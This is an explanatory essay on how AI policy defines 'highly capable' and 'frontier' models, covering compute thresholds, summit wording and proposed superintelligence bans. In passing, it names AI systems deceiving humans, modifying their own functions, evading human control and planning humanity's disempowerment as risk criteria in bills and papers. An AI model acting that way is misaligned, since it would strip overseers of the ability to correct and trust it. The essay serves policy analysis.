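# "Highly capable" foundation models: capability terms with a threshold and no ceiling

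## What "highly capable" adds to "foundation model"

A foundation model is an AI model that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. Bommasani, Hudson, Adeli and colleagues at Stanford University proposed the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are foundation models, and so are many models for images, speech and computer code. The definition requires breadth but no minimum level of capability, so even a small model that runs on a phone can qualify.

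Since 2023, governments, legislators and AI companies have often wanted to refer only to the powerful end of that range. They have mostly done so with a qualifier that narrows "foundation model" to a more capable subset, as in "highly capable foundation model". "Frontier model" and "model with high-impact capabilities" serve the same purpose. A qualifier of this kind sets a threshold that a model must reach for the term to apply, though the wording doesn't specify where that threshold is. It usually sets no ceiling, or upper limit, so the term can continue to apply as models improve.

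### Why lawmakers want a subset, and how they measure it

"Highly capable" is there partly to limit the burden on developers. There are thousands of foundation models, many of them from universities and small firms, and it makes little sense to require tests for help with biological weapons on a model that struggles with basic summaries. The worry is about models near the top of the range, where new abilities tend to appear first and people have had little time to learn what can be done with them.

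The other part is legal. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI and observes that people often use "foundation model", "generative AI" and "frontier AI" interchangeably. This does little harm in conversation, but a statute's definition determines which models the law covers and what the enforcing agency may do. Courts in many jurisdictions interpret legal terms by their "ordinary meaning", which may differ from what experts had in mind. Drafters therefore tend to define the broad class and the subset separately. For example, the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists "foundation model" and "frontier model" as separate defined terms.

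To mark off the subset, lawmakers have most often turned to training compute, the total number of calculations that go into training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. It is an amount and not a speed: FLOP per second describe a chip, FLOP describe a whole training run. For language models a common approximation is

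training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word fragments it processes in training. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens comes out at about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer can work this out before training starts, without testing anything. But training compute is a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for the capability or risk that matters, and two models with the same figure can differ a good deal if one has better data or better training methods behind it.

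### A scale with no top

"Capable" is a gradable adjective, meaning that one thing can be more capable than another. The linguists Christopher Kennedy and Louise McNally sort such adjectives by the shape of their scales in *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates* (2005). The scale for "full" has a maximum, since a completely full glass cannot get fuller. "Completely tall" sounds wrong because the scale for "tall" has no maximum. As a description of a model in general, "capable" is like "tall", so a model cannot become too good to count as highly capable.

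Naming a task supplies an end point that the bare adjective lacks, so "fully capable of writing a working computer virus" is good English. Some policies rely on this second use to state a capability threshold, which is defined by something a model can do. The threshold is still only a lower limit, since a model that can write the virus and do much else besides is also over it.

The lower limit of "tall" depends on the comparison. Kennedy argues in *Vagueness and Grammar* (2007) that an adjective like this applies to things that have enough of the property to stand out in the context. A man of 1.80 metres is tall among jockeys but short among professional basketball players. Similarly, a model that stood out in 2023 may look ordinary beside its 2026 successors. The threshold still depends on the comparison when "highly" is added. On Kennedy and McNally's account of the similar word "very",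 a very tall person is tall compared with people who are already tall. If "highly" works the same way, it raises the threshold by an unspecified amount.

Drafters can replace the adjective with a number, but any exact limit on a continuous scale has near-identical cases on either side. Suppose the limit is 10^25 FLOP. By the approximation above, a model with 70 billion parameters falls just under it after training on 23.8 trillion tokens and just over it after 23.9 trillion. Tests are unlikely to distinguish the two models, yet only the second carries legal duties. Philosophers discuss the same puzzle using a heap of sand, which is still a heap after someone removes a single grain.

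Law still draws such lines, as with voting ages and drivers' blood alcohol limits, because a developer who faces penalties has to know before the training run whether the rules apply. Without a stated line, a court would have to draw one case by case, with the developer already on trial. A fixed line misclassifies some models in both directions and gives developers an incentive to stop just short of it. The fair test of a number like 10^25 is therefore whether it catches roughly the right models with tolerable drawbacks, not whether something special happens to a model at that exact point.

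The phrase "threshold foundation model" appears to have no established use in law or research. It is safest to read it as a plain description of a foundation model above some set threshold.

### Thresholds that stay put and thresholds that move

A fixed threshold stays the same until someone changes it. If c is a model's score on the chosen measure and T is the threshold, the model counts as highly capable when c ≥ T. A moving threshold compares the model with the best models at the time, so the model counts when c ≥ B(t), where B(t) is the best score at time t, perhaps minus some margin. B(t) rises as the best models improve, without anyone having to amend the definition.

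Fixed thresholds become outdated as technology improves. In the 1990s, the United States controlled exports of "high-performance computers" using a threshold that began at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon exceeded it. According to *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, the threshold needed six updates within a decade, and the controls became less and less effective at keeping computing power from American adversaries. The review treats this as an example of "governance misspecification", the drift of a legal term away from its purpose. The equivalent for AI is a threshold that covers more and more models as computing gets cheaper, including models that are no longer a concern.

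One remedy is to write a procedure for changing the definition into the law. According to Congress Docket, an unofficial summary, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill that U.S. Senator Josh Hawley introduced in September of that year, defines an "advanced artificial intelligence system" as one above 10^26 operations but lets the Secretary of Energy propose another definition, which Congress must approve. A year later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar also used the word "advanced" in their own AI bill but set the threshold at 10^25, a tenth as high.

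A moving threshold avoids the updates and keeps the group small, but models can leave the group without changing. A model that could give real help to someone building a weapon when it was released can still give that help two years later, when a dozen stronger models have come out and it no longer counts as one of the best. That may be acceptable if the aim is to follow the newest and least understood systems, but it is a serious defect if the aim is to contain a particular danger. B(t) can also be hard to determine, since the best model at the time may be one that a company hasn't released.

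### Terms that seem to name an end point

"Highly capable" has no ceiling, meaning that a system can't improve so much that the term stops applying. "Human-level AI" seems to have one because it names a level. It does if "human-level" means exactly as good as people, but not if it means at least as good. People use it both ways, much as they do with "warm". Hot water is strictly warm, but someone who calls a bath warm leads others to expect that it isn't hot.

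AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, is also used in two ways. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This definition sets only a threshold, so a system far beyond it still counts as AGI. News reports, however, usually treat AGI as a stage before superintelligence. In Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), for example, AGI could equal human reasoning, and superintelligence surpasses AGI. People who learn the terms this way will assume that "AGI" has a ceiling, though the charter's definition doesn't include one.

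"Superintelligence" has no next stage above it, and its usual meaning, better than people, has no upper limit. The word could, however, lose its lower limit. In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that American government documents would from then on use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* remarks that he seemed unaware of the word's specific meaning. If this usage spread, "superintelligence" could come to mean any AI, and a statute that left the word undefined could be read that broadly.

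### A ceiling is not a legal cap

A legal cap forbids building or using models above some level. It differs from a ceiling on a capability term, above which the term and its duties no longer apply to a model. A developer whose model exceeds a legal cap has broken the law, but the cap doesn't change what the term means, just as a speed limit of 50 km/h makes faster driving illegal without changing the meaning of "fast".

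The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill from Sanders and Casar, would impose a legal cap. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders announced the forthcoming bill on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and the threshold had changed by the time the sponsors unveiled it on 23 September. The sponsors' summary for the first announcement, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems whose capabilities "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. In the sponsors' 23 September wording, quoted by Common Dreams, the system "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the text of the bill in similar terms. The first version would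 have banned AGI in Roll Call's sense, a system that only equals people, but the second would not, at least under this test.

Neither wording specifies which people the system must outperform. Some systems of 2026 might already arguably qualify if the comparison is with an average adult, but far fewer would if it is with the leading expert in each field. Both versions also include an alternative test that doesn't require this comparison, which is whether the system can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, but nobody could safely check that by trial.

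The ban depends on the definition having no ceiling. If "artificial superintelligence" stopped applying above some level, a developer could escape the ban by building something stronger.

The bill also sets a lower threshold, based on training compute. Stan reports that it defines "advanced" AI systems as those trained on 10^25 or more operations. Work on them would pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place, and companies would then need a charter from the department. The temporary pause therefore depends on a proxy for capability, while the permanent ban depends on capability itself. Accounts differ on what the bill does between these two thresholds. According to Roll Call, Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive humans, to modify their own functions or to "uplift"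 the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign. The difference matters because each of these characteristics comes in degrees, so a ban on them could apply well before anyone built a superintelligence. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress of the time.

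On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed a looser kind of cap. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". They also say developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The first threshold would depend on monitorability, roughly whether people can still see and understand what a model is doing. In a post the same day, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman wrote that the limits can increase as confidence in safety measures increases and human capabilities grow. The proposal assumes that systems can be more or less superintelligent and would limit how far up that range developers go, which would make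 little sense if "superintelligence" had a ceiling.

The idea is not yet a legal cap. It contains no number, and Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that it also leaves open who would verify compliance and what would follow a breach. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had called for legislation a few hours earlier. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), he would prefer a law against training or deploying models above certain capability levels without suitable safeguards, with an agency to set the levels. He also wants federal rules to be a "floor, not a ceiling", but by this he means that states could set stricter rules, and he is not referring to the capability of the models. Casar answered that AI too powerful for humans to control needs a ban, Common Dreams (2026) reported.

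OpenAI suggests perplexity as a measure, "used alongside other evaluations". Perplexity reflects how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's uncertainty about the next token is, on average, the same as in a choice among eight equally likely tokens. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has conceded that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes comparison hard. According to Diario TI, he also concedes that it misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

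Perplexity has two further problems as a measure. First, real text is never wholly predictable, so perplexity has a floor that no model can get below, and near that floor large gains in ability might barely change the score. The measure would then impose a ceiling that the proposal's wording does not. Second, models passed people on perplexity before anyone seriously called them superintelligent. Shlegeris, Roger, Chan and colleagues, in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022), found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small language models of the time. Perplexity may help to rank models, but it cannot on its own show how much smarter than people a model has become.

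## "Highly capable foundation model" in the policy papers of 2023

The phrase "highly capable foundation model" became common in AI policy in the months after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. One of the first prominent documents to use it was Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023), a white paper published on 25 May. Nine days earlier, Sam Altman had suggested to US senators that the government license and test AI models "above a threshold of capabilities" (The Washington Times, 2023). Microsoft, which had built the supercomputer used to develop GPT-4, endorsed the suggestion and tried to describe the models that would need a licence.

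### Microsoft's licensing plan

The wording in the white paper varies. The foreword uses "highly capable AI foundation models", the pages on licensing mostly use "highly capable AI models", and other passages use "powerful" or "advanced" instead. The descriptions don't quite match either. In one place Microsoft describes a new class of model that learns from internet-scale data and handles unfamiliar tasks straight away, with GPT-4 as the example. In another it limits the term to the few models that are "very advanced in their capabilities and in some cases, redefining the frontier". GPT-4 fitted both descriptions in May 2023 but would now fit only the first.

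Microsoft wanted a new government agency to license the development and deployment of highly capable foundation models. Developers would have to give notice of large training runs, look for dangerous or "breakthrough" capabilities, have internal and outside experts test the model before release, and keep monitoring it afterwards. Data centre operators would also need licences. They would have to meet security requirements, and might have to tell the regulator when a customer's use of computing power looked like a large training run. Microsoft's *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally* presented the plan to a European audience and used the same phrase.

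Microsoft proposed basing the threshold on training compute at first and moving to capabilities "in short order". It expected compute to become a less reliable proxy for capability as better algorithms got more out of each calculation. The later threshold would depend on abilities that matter for safety and security, or on breakthroughs that people need to understand before going further. Using breakthroughs would make it closer to a moving threshold than the fixed one that abilities would give, since a breakthrough is new only for a while. Microsoft gave neither a compute figure nor a list of capabilities, but it offered to share its specialised knowledge with the governments that would set the threshold. This would have given the leading developers a say in who needed a licence.

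In September 2023 Microsoft backed a framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley that included licensing under an independent oversight body (*Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, 2023). Altman testified to the Senate again in May 2025, alongside Microsoft's president Brad Smith, and Fortune (2025) found Altman's testimony "worlds away" from his earlier call for a licensing agency. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) still refers to "highly capable models", but under this framework the company itself monitors its most capable models for early signs of high-risk capabilities and examines them more closely if it finds any.

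### Frontier AI as a dangerous subset

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., July 2023) defines "frontier AI" models as "highly capable foundation models" that also "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and not all of them endorsed every claim.

The words "foundation model" exclude narrow systems, even very dangerous ones, from this definition of frontier AI. The paper's example is a drug-discovery system that researchers set to look for toxic molecules. It produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. The paper argues that targeted laws can deal with people who build narrow tools of this sort, because they intend the harm or can at least foresee it. A foundation model does count as frontier AI if someone could fine-tune it (train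 it further on specialised data) until it posed the same danger.

"Highly capable" adds little to the definition. It has no test of its own, unlike "high-impact capabilities", the similarly named category in EU law. The closest thing to a test is a footnote that describes frontier systems as general-purpose ones whose capabilities are "relatively advanced and novel". A foundation model that can help a beginner make a biological weapon is presumably highly capable already, so the condition about danger almost entirely determines which models qualify. A model that translates superbly and drafts good contracts does not qualify if there is no reason to suspect that it has dangerous capabilities.

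"Frontier AI Regulation" counts only severe harm, which it defines as significant physical harm or the disruption of key functions of society on a global scale, whether by misuse or by accident. It lists help with biological and chemical weapons, highly persuasive personalised disinformation, unprecedented cyberattacks and the evasion of human control. Biased hiring decisions don't bring a model into the category, though other laws may cover them. The paper also measures danger against what people could do without the model. If instructions for a weapon are already easy to find, a model's ability to repeat them adds little danger and shouldn't count.

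The word "could" widens the category further. The paper reports no sign that any model in use in mid-2023 had capabilities this dangerous, so a definition that said "does" would have covered no known model. It calls for safeguards to begin before a developer knows what a model can do, and considers it prudent to assume that the next generation might qualify. But "could" sets no clear limit, since one can imagine nearly any large model turning out to have an unexpected dangerous capability. The appendix on regulation therefore requires "good reason to believe" that a model could be dangerous. It does not specify how much evidence makes a good reason, and the size of the category depends on that.

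Nothing in the definition sets a ceiling. A model far more dangerous than any of the examples is still frontier AI.

Some of the authors would have preferred a definition that left out danger and covered any development that pushes the frontier of broad capabilities, for example by using more training compute than systems already in use. A regulator could apply this definition without first assessing danger. But its threshold would rise as the frontier advanced, like the one in the later wording of the UK and Seoul AI summits, so dangerous models could stop being covered.

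### How a model can enter or leave the category

Anderljung and colleagues call frontier AI "a dynamic category", and their reasons differ from the usual one that the best models keep improving.

A model can leave the category without any change in its abilities if defences improve. Suppose a model can guide a beginner through ordering the DNA for a dangerous virus. If the companies that synthesise DNA start to screen every order and refuse such sequences, the same guidance leads to much less harm, and the model may no longer pose a severe risk. A model may also leave the category because people come to understand the risk better and find it smaller than they feared.

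Better algorithms let smaller training runs produce the same dangerous abilities. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given result, a model that once took 10^26 FLOP takes 5 × 10^25, and more developers can afford to train it. A fixed compute threshold does not account for either change.

### What a legal definition would have to do

"Frontier AI Regulation" describes its own definition as too imprecise for binding rules, and its Appendix A discusses how to write a better one. It borrows criteria from legal scholarship: a definition should cover neither too much nor too little, be precise and flexible, and be easy for non-experts to apply. The appendix adds two requirements specific to frontier AI. The definition should cover only models that there is good reason to suspect of having dangerous capabilities, and developers should be able to tell before training whether a planned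 model falls under it.

These demands conflict because the best evidence of danger comes from testing a finished model, but before training there is only a plan for its data, algorithms and compute.

A legislature could let an expert regulator keep a list of the capabilities that count as dangerous enough, and revise it as technology and society change and as the regulator learns from experience. But the list might still prove too rigid for the pace of AI, or grow year by year until it burdened harmless work, which the authors call "regulatory creep". It also wouldn't tell a developer whether a planned model will have a listed capability. A legislature could restrain the regulator by naming factors to weigh, such as how much additional harm a capability could cause and how likely that harm is, but the authors expect such estimates to be "exceedingly difficult and contentious".

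Even "foundation model" is hard to define in law. The usual definition depends on broad training data and a wide range of uses, both of which are matters of degree. The authors suggest that data are broad if they cover many economically or strategically useful tasks, so a large collection of web text would qualify but a set of weather records would not. A regulator could instead list particular designs, such as language models built on the transformer, the standard architecture, or particular behaviours, such as answering questions competently on many subjects. The authors don't find any of these approaches fully satisfying. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) treats both "foundation" and "frontier" as contentious terms whose meaning shifts, and suggests that "general purpose" may serve regulation better.

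### Classifying a model before training

The remaining word, "could", is the hardest to apply in advance. Anderljung and colleagues say that no rigorous method can tell before training whether a model will have dangerous capabilities. They offer options but no definite recommendation.

The simplest threshold is a fixed amount of training compute, and "Frontier AI Regulation" gives 10^26 FLOP as an example. A developer can check a planned run against it in advance. Compute also correlates with the breadth and depth of a model's abilities. A run of that size would have cost roughly $100 million or more at the time, so a developer who exceeded the threshold could probably afford to comply.

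The figure of 10^26 operations was based on the size of existing models. It was meant to be perhaps larger than any earlier training run had used, and estimates suggested that it would be. In May 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds* still placed 10^26 to 10^27 operations above the frontier. The choice made sense if the aim was to cover the next generation of models and exclude existing ones, but it isn't evidence that danger begins at 10^26.

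Since algorithms improve, the chance that a dangerous model slips under a fixed line grows with time. The authors suggest that the line could fall by a formula based on benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, much as some sums of money in US law rise with inflation. One way to write such a rule is

T(t) = T₀ / E(t),

where T₀ is the original threshold and E(t) is the gain in efficiency since then. If developers can match an old benchmark result with a quarter of the compute, E(t) is 4 and a threshold of 10^26 falls to 2.5 × 10^25. The number in the law falls so that the level of capability it stands for can stay roughly where it was. This needs a benchmark that still separates models at that level. If they all score close to the maximum, nobody can calculate E(t) from it. An early draft of California's Senate Bill 1047 pursued the same aim without a formula. According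 to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), it covered models that one could reasonably expect to perform as well as a 10^26-operation model of 2024, but the final version dropped this wording.

Another option is to set the threshold at the most capable model that has passed tests for danger. The reasoning is that if a strong model is safe, weaker ones should be too, so regulation need only cover models that exceed it. The threshold would rise each time a stronger model passed. Unlike a threshold tied to the best current model, it would not rise when a dangerous model came out.

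This comes closer to what the regulator cares about, but it is much harder to apply in advance. A new model may use less compute than the safe one and still have better data or a more efficient algorithm. The regulator would have to separate trivial differences from risky ones, using information that companies guard closely. A model "known to be safe" may also not remain so, because the same paper describes how users can draw new abilities out of a finished model, for instance by telling it to reason step by step or connecting it to a search engine.

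Any compute threshold also has a loophole. One developer could train a model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP and publish it, and another could train it further with 4 × 10^25. The total would exceed a threshold of 10^26, though neither developer would have exceeded it alone. The paper suggests some minimal requirements on publishing models that used a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold amount.

#### Predict, then test

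Developers can try to forecast a model's abilities by training smaller versions first and using scaling laws, which relate compute, data and model size to a model's error on its training task. Overall error falls quite predictably as models grow, but success at a particular task may be less predictable. Researchers had seen language models improve suddenly at arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi.

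Critics had argued that such jumps were an artifact of scoring. If a test gives marks only for a completely correct answer, a model can improve for a long time before its score suddenly rises from zero. Partial credit would show steady progress. Anderljung and colleagues accept that scoring matters but doubt that it settles the question. People care whether a self-driving car crashes, even if it did most of the driving correctly. There are also many ways to give partial credit, and nobody knows beforehand which one will predict the real result. This seems right for regulation, because a regulator who can't tell when a model will first succeed can't classify it with confidence, even if its underlying abilities grow smoothly.

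The paper therefore accepts that any definition will cover too many models, and it relies on clear exemptions and later tests to limit the burden. All models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP would be exempt, which would spare small companies and universities. Developers of models above that threshold would assess them during and immediately after training. If severe risk looked extremely unlikely, no extra restrictions would apply to the model's release. If the tests found no evidence of severe risk but left substantial uncertainty, the model would be closely monitored, perhaps for 12 months, before being cleared. A model with severe risks that nobody could reliably control would not be released. Developers would also run a lighter assessment every few months, since new techniques can make an old model more capable.

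A licence to deploy a model can depend on tests of the finished product, but a licence to develop one has to rely on the plan and on precautions such as security against theft. The paper describes licensing as justified only for the highest-risk work and possibly excessive for the models of 2023, a more cautious position on licensing than Microsoft had taken in May.

This works for half of the problem. Testing can exempt a harmless model above the compute threshold, but it can't find a dangerous one below it, because developers there don't have to run the tests. How much that matters depends on what the regulation requires. Reporting a training run costs little, so a legislator can set the threshold low and accept that it will catch many harmless models. A licence is expensive, which is a reason to set the threshold higher. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) later advised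 policymakers, by default, to choose thresholds that align with the intent of the regulation and then consider what is practical.

### Seger and colleagues on open release

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) deals with a different question, whether to publish models that already exist. It uses "open-source" to mean that anyone can download at least a model's architecture and its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Three of its authors, Markus Anderljung, Anton Korinek and Jonas Schuett, had also worked on *Frontier AI Regulation*.

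"Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models" defines highly capable models as foundation models that "exhibit high performance across a broad domain of cognitive tasks" and often do those tasks "as well as, or better than, a human". The words "or better than" leave the definition without a ceiling. The threshold is vague, because the paper doesn't specify how high the performance must be, how often a model must match a human, or which human to compare it with. "Exhibit" refers to what a model has shown it can do, and the definition doesn't require the model to be dangerous. A highly capable model can therefore be safe to publish, and the paper claims only that some will be too risky to open-source, "at least initially".

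"Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models" deliberately avoids the term "frontier" because a model that could cause serious harm may soon be behind the frontier. The cost of matching an earlier leading model falls quickly. By the paper's figures, training GPT-3, the most powerful foundation model of June 2020, cost at least $4.6 million, and by September 2022 an equally powerful model was theoretically available for $450,000. The drop came from cheaper computing and better algorithms.

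Because the decision to publish comes after training, a developer can test the model's capabilities instead of estimating them from its training compute. But the tests also have to cover what the model could do after other people modify it. Anyone with the weights can remove safeguards or fine-tune the model for new purposes, and deleting a single line of code disabled the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The developer also can't recall a model once it is published. Seger and colleagues therefore recommend risk assessments that consider such changes, and alternatives such as staged release or controlled access for researchers. A model that is too risky to publish today could become safe to publish later, as safety methods improve and society gets better at withstanding misuse.

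## "Match or exceed the most advanced models": the summit definition

In November 2023 the UK government hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and chose "frontier AI" as its subject. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the government's introduction for participants, defines this as "highly capable" general-purpose models that can handle many different kinds of task and whose abilities "match or exceed" those found in "today's most advanced models". A model qualifies by comparison with other models, and the definition includes no training compute threshold or test of danger.

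The introduction's glossary adds that frontier models are "most often foundation models". According to the UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the summit, frontier models were then mainly large language models such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard.

### How the wording changed

The 28 countries and the European Union used a longer version in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It has "could perform" where the introduction has "can perform", and it adds "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". Narrow AI performs one task or a small set of tasks, such as designing proteins. The sentence does not make clear whether a narrow system must also match the most advanced models or only be dangerous.

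In February 2024 the British government reused the wording in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which discussed possible legislation. It used the wording to define "highly capable general-purpose AI" and replaced "AI models" with "foundation models". In this version, "highly capable" means matching or exceeding the most advanced models. In the summit version, the phrase could still be a separate requirement, which would exclude even the best models in a period when all models were weak.

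Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Zhipu.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The unofficial copy in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that the definition changed from "models" to "models or systems" and from "today's most advanced models" to "the most advanced models".

A system can include software around the model, such as a web browser or a program that breaks a goal into steps. With these additions, a model that falls short on its own might match the best ones. But the Seoul text compares systems with "models", so it's unclear whether the best models get the same tools in the comparison.

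Removing "today's" also makes it easier to read the definition as referring to the best models at whatever time someone applies it. Taken literally, "today's" would fix the threshold at the best models of October 2023, and any model as good as GPT-4 would permanently count as frontier AI. The British government evidently didn't intend that, since its glossary places frontier AI "at the cutting edge of technological advancement".

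Shevlane and colleagues had proposed a looser comparison earlier in 2023, which Schuett (2023) quotes in full in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. Their definition requires frontier models to be "close to, or exceeding, the average capabilities of the most capable existing models" and "different from other models" in scale, design or "their resulting mix of capabilities and behaviors".

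The first condition sets a lower threshold than the summit's, because a model can fall slightly short of the leading group's average and still qualify. The second can exclude a model that the summit definition includes, such as a near-copy of a leading model, which matches the best models but is not different from them. The summit definition considers only strength, while Shevlane and colleagues pick out models that are both strong and unfamiliar, which makes sense if the purpose is to decide what to test.

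The wording was still being cited in late 2026, but it is less clear that governments were still using it in new drafts. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026), written by academics at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras rather than by officials, cites both the UK and the Seoul versions and describes the result as "a moving capability boundary". It also reports that there is no single agreed definition of frontier AI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts four more companies that joined the Seoul commitments after the summit, and twelve companies with published safety policies by December 2025. Several US states have meanwhile defined frontier models by training compute.

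### Why the threshold moves and no ceiling arises

The summit definition sets a moving threshold with no margin. A model qualifies if c ≥ B(t), where c is its capability and B(t) is the capability of the best models at the time. A company that releases a stronger model raises the threshold for all models, including its own earlier ones.

The words "or exceed" mean that the definition has no upper limit. A model that surpasses every existing one qualifies, and then becomes part of the standard for the next. The best general-purpose model of the day is always in the category. The category also extends beyond human ability, since some highly capable models are expected to show "superhuman performance across a range of tasks", according to the British document of February 2024. The EU's AI Act uses a similar comparison for "high-impact capabilities".

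For the same reason, the category can never be empty. If progress stopped and researchers thoroughly understood the leading models, those models would still be frontier AI, even if they posed no serious risk.

The definition is harder to apply than it looks because "capabilities" is plural, and different models may lead in different ones. Suppose one model leads at programming and another at biology. If a model must match both leaders in their best subjects, a third model that is a close second in each may fail. The leaders may fail too, since neither matches the other in its best subject. If matching one leader in one subject is enough, a specialised model with modest general abilities could qualify. The summit introduction does not specify which reading applies, and in 2023 the government was still trying to identify where the frontier was.

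### Overtaken but no safer

The main objection to this definition is that a model leaves the category when rivals release something better, even though the model is as dangerous as before. Seger and colleagues avoided the word "frontier" for this reason.

A diagram in the UK government's discussion paper puts narrow AI with dangerous capabilities within the summit's scope and "sub-frontier foundation models" outside it. A specialised model that could help someone design a pathogen would therefore be on the agenda, but a general-purpose model that offered the same help would not be if better general-purpose models existed.

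An overtaken model may even become more dangerous, since better prompts, new tools and further training can improve it after release. According to the same discussion paper, these improvements cost little compared with the original training, so many people could make them if they had easy access to the model. The paper also reports that better algorithms had each year roughly halved the compute needed for a given result. Once the frontier has moved well past a level of ability, far more developers can build models at that level, and none of those models would count as frontier AI.

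The commitments that companies signed at Seoul apply to "frontier AI models or systems only". They include assessing risks across a model's whole life, but on a literal reading of the definition, that commitment stops applying once the model no longer matches the most advanced ones. A company that always stayed a little behind its rivals could sign the commitments and never have a model that they covered. The commitments are voluntary, which limits the practical harm. If a law with penalties used the same definition, a developer's legal duties would depend on its competitors' release dates.

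### What can be said for a moving threshold

One defence of the definition is that it suits the summit's purpose. The Bletchley Declaration attributes risk partly to the fact that the capabilities of frontier models "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". By the time rivals overtake a model, people have had months or years to find out what it can do. The summit introduction also left bias, misinformation and mass automation to existing international processes and each country's own policies, to complement that work rather than duplicate it. This is a good defence of the definition as a way to choose what to discuss, but a weaker defence of the Seoul commitments, because understanding a danger doesn't remove it.

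Another answer is to apply the comparison only once, when a developer trains or releases a model, and to keep the duties in place afterwards. A model that was at the frontier in 2024 would then still carry its duties in 2026. But a company that first reached the 2024 level in 2026 would have no duties, even if its model were just as dangerous as the older one.

#### A set distance below the largest training run

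A regulator can also add a margin. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, examine "frontier-connected thresholds", which cover every model within a set distance of the largest training run so far. If C is a model's training compute and M(t) is the largest amount that anyone has used by time t, the model counts when

C ≥ M(t) / 10^k.

With k = 1, the threshold is a tenth of the largest run. The largest model of 2023 in their data was Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold would have been about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. In their example, a regulator measures the largest existing model at the start of a three-month period and applies the threshold to every model trained in that period, so developers would know the threshold before they began training.

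Kumar and Manning forecast how many models such a rule would cover. They project the total compute available for AI, estimate the share that goes to training, and divide that share among models of different sizes following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. Their median forecast for 2025 to 2028 is 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest (k = 1). A narrower margin of k = 0.5, or about a third of the largest run, gives 6 to 8 a year, and k = 1.5 gives 20 to 24.

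A fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers more models every year. The median forecast is a running total that rises from 23 models at the end of 2024 to 165 at the end of 2028. Counting only new models, the fixed threshold adds about 22 in 2025 and 48 in 2028, while the moving threshold adds about 15 each year. A regulator's yearly work would therefore differ between the two, but by less than a comparison of 165 with 15 suggests.

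The forecasts are also uncertain. The 90 per cent interval for models within a factor of ten runs from 6 to 35 a year, and the actual numbers from 2020 to 2023 were 7, 19, 16 and 11. The data come from a list of notable models, so they miss some of the smaller ones.

The margin delays a model's exit from the definition but doesn't prevent it. Kumar and Manning cite growth of four to five times a year in the compute behind frontier models. At that rate, the largest model of its day falls below a tenth of the new maximum after about a year and a half. A margin in compute can also miss distilled models, which are small models trained on the outputs of stronger ones. Ravindran and colleagues describe how distillation can pass on new patterns of reasoning at much lower cost. The small model may come close to the stronger one in some abilities even though its own training run is far below the threshold.

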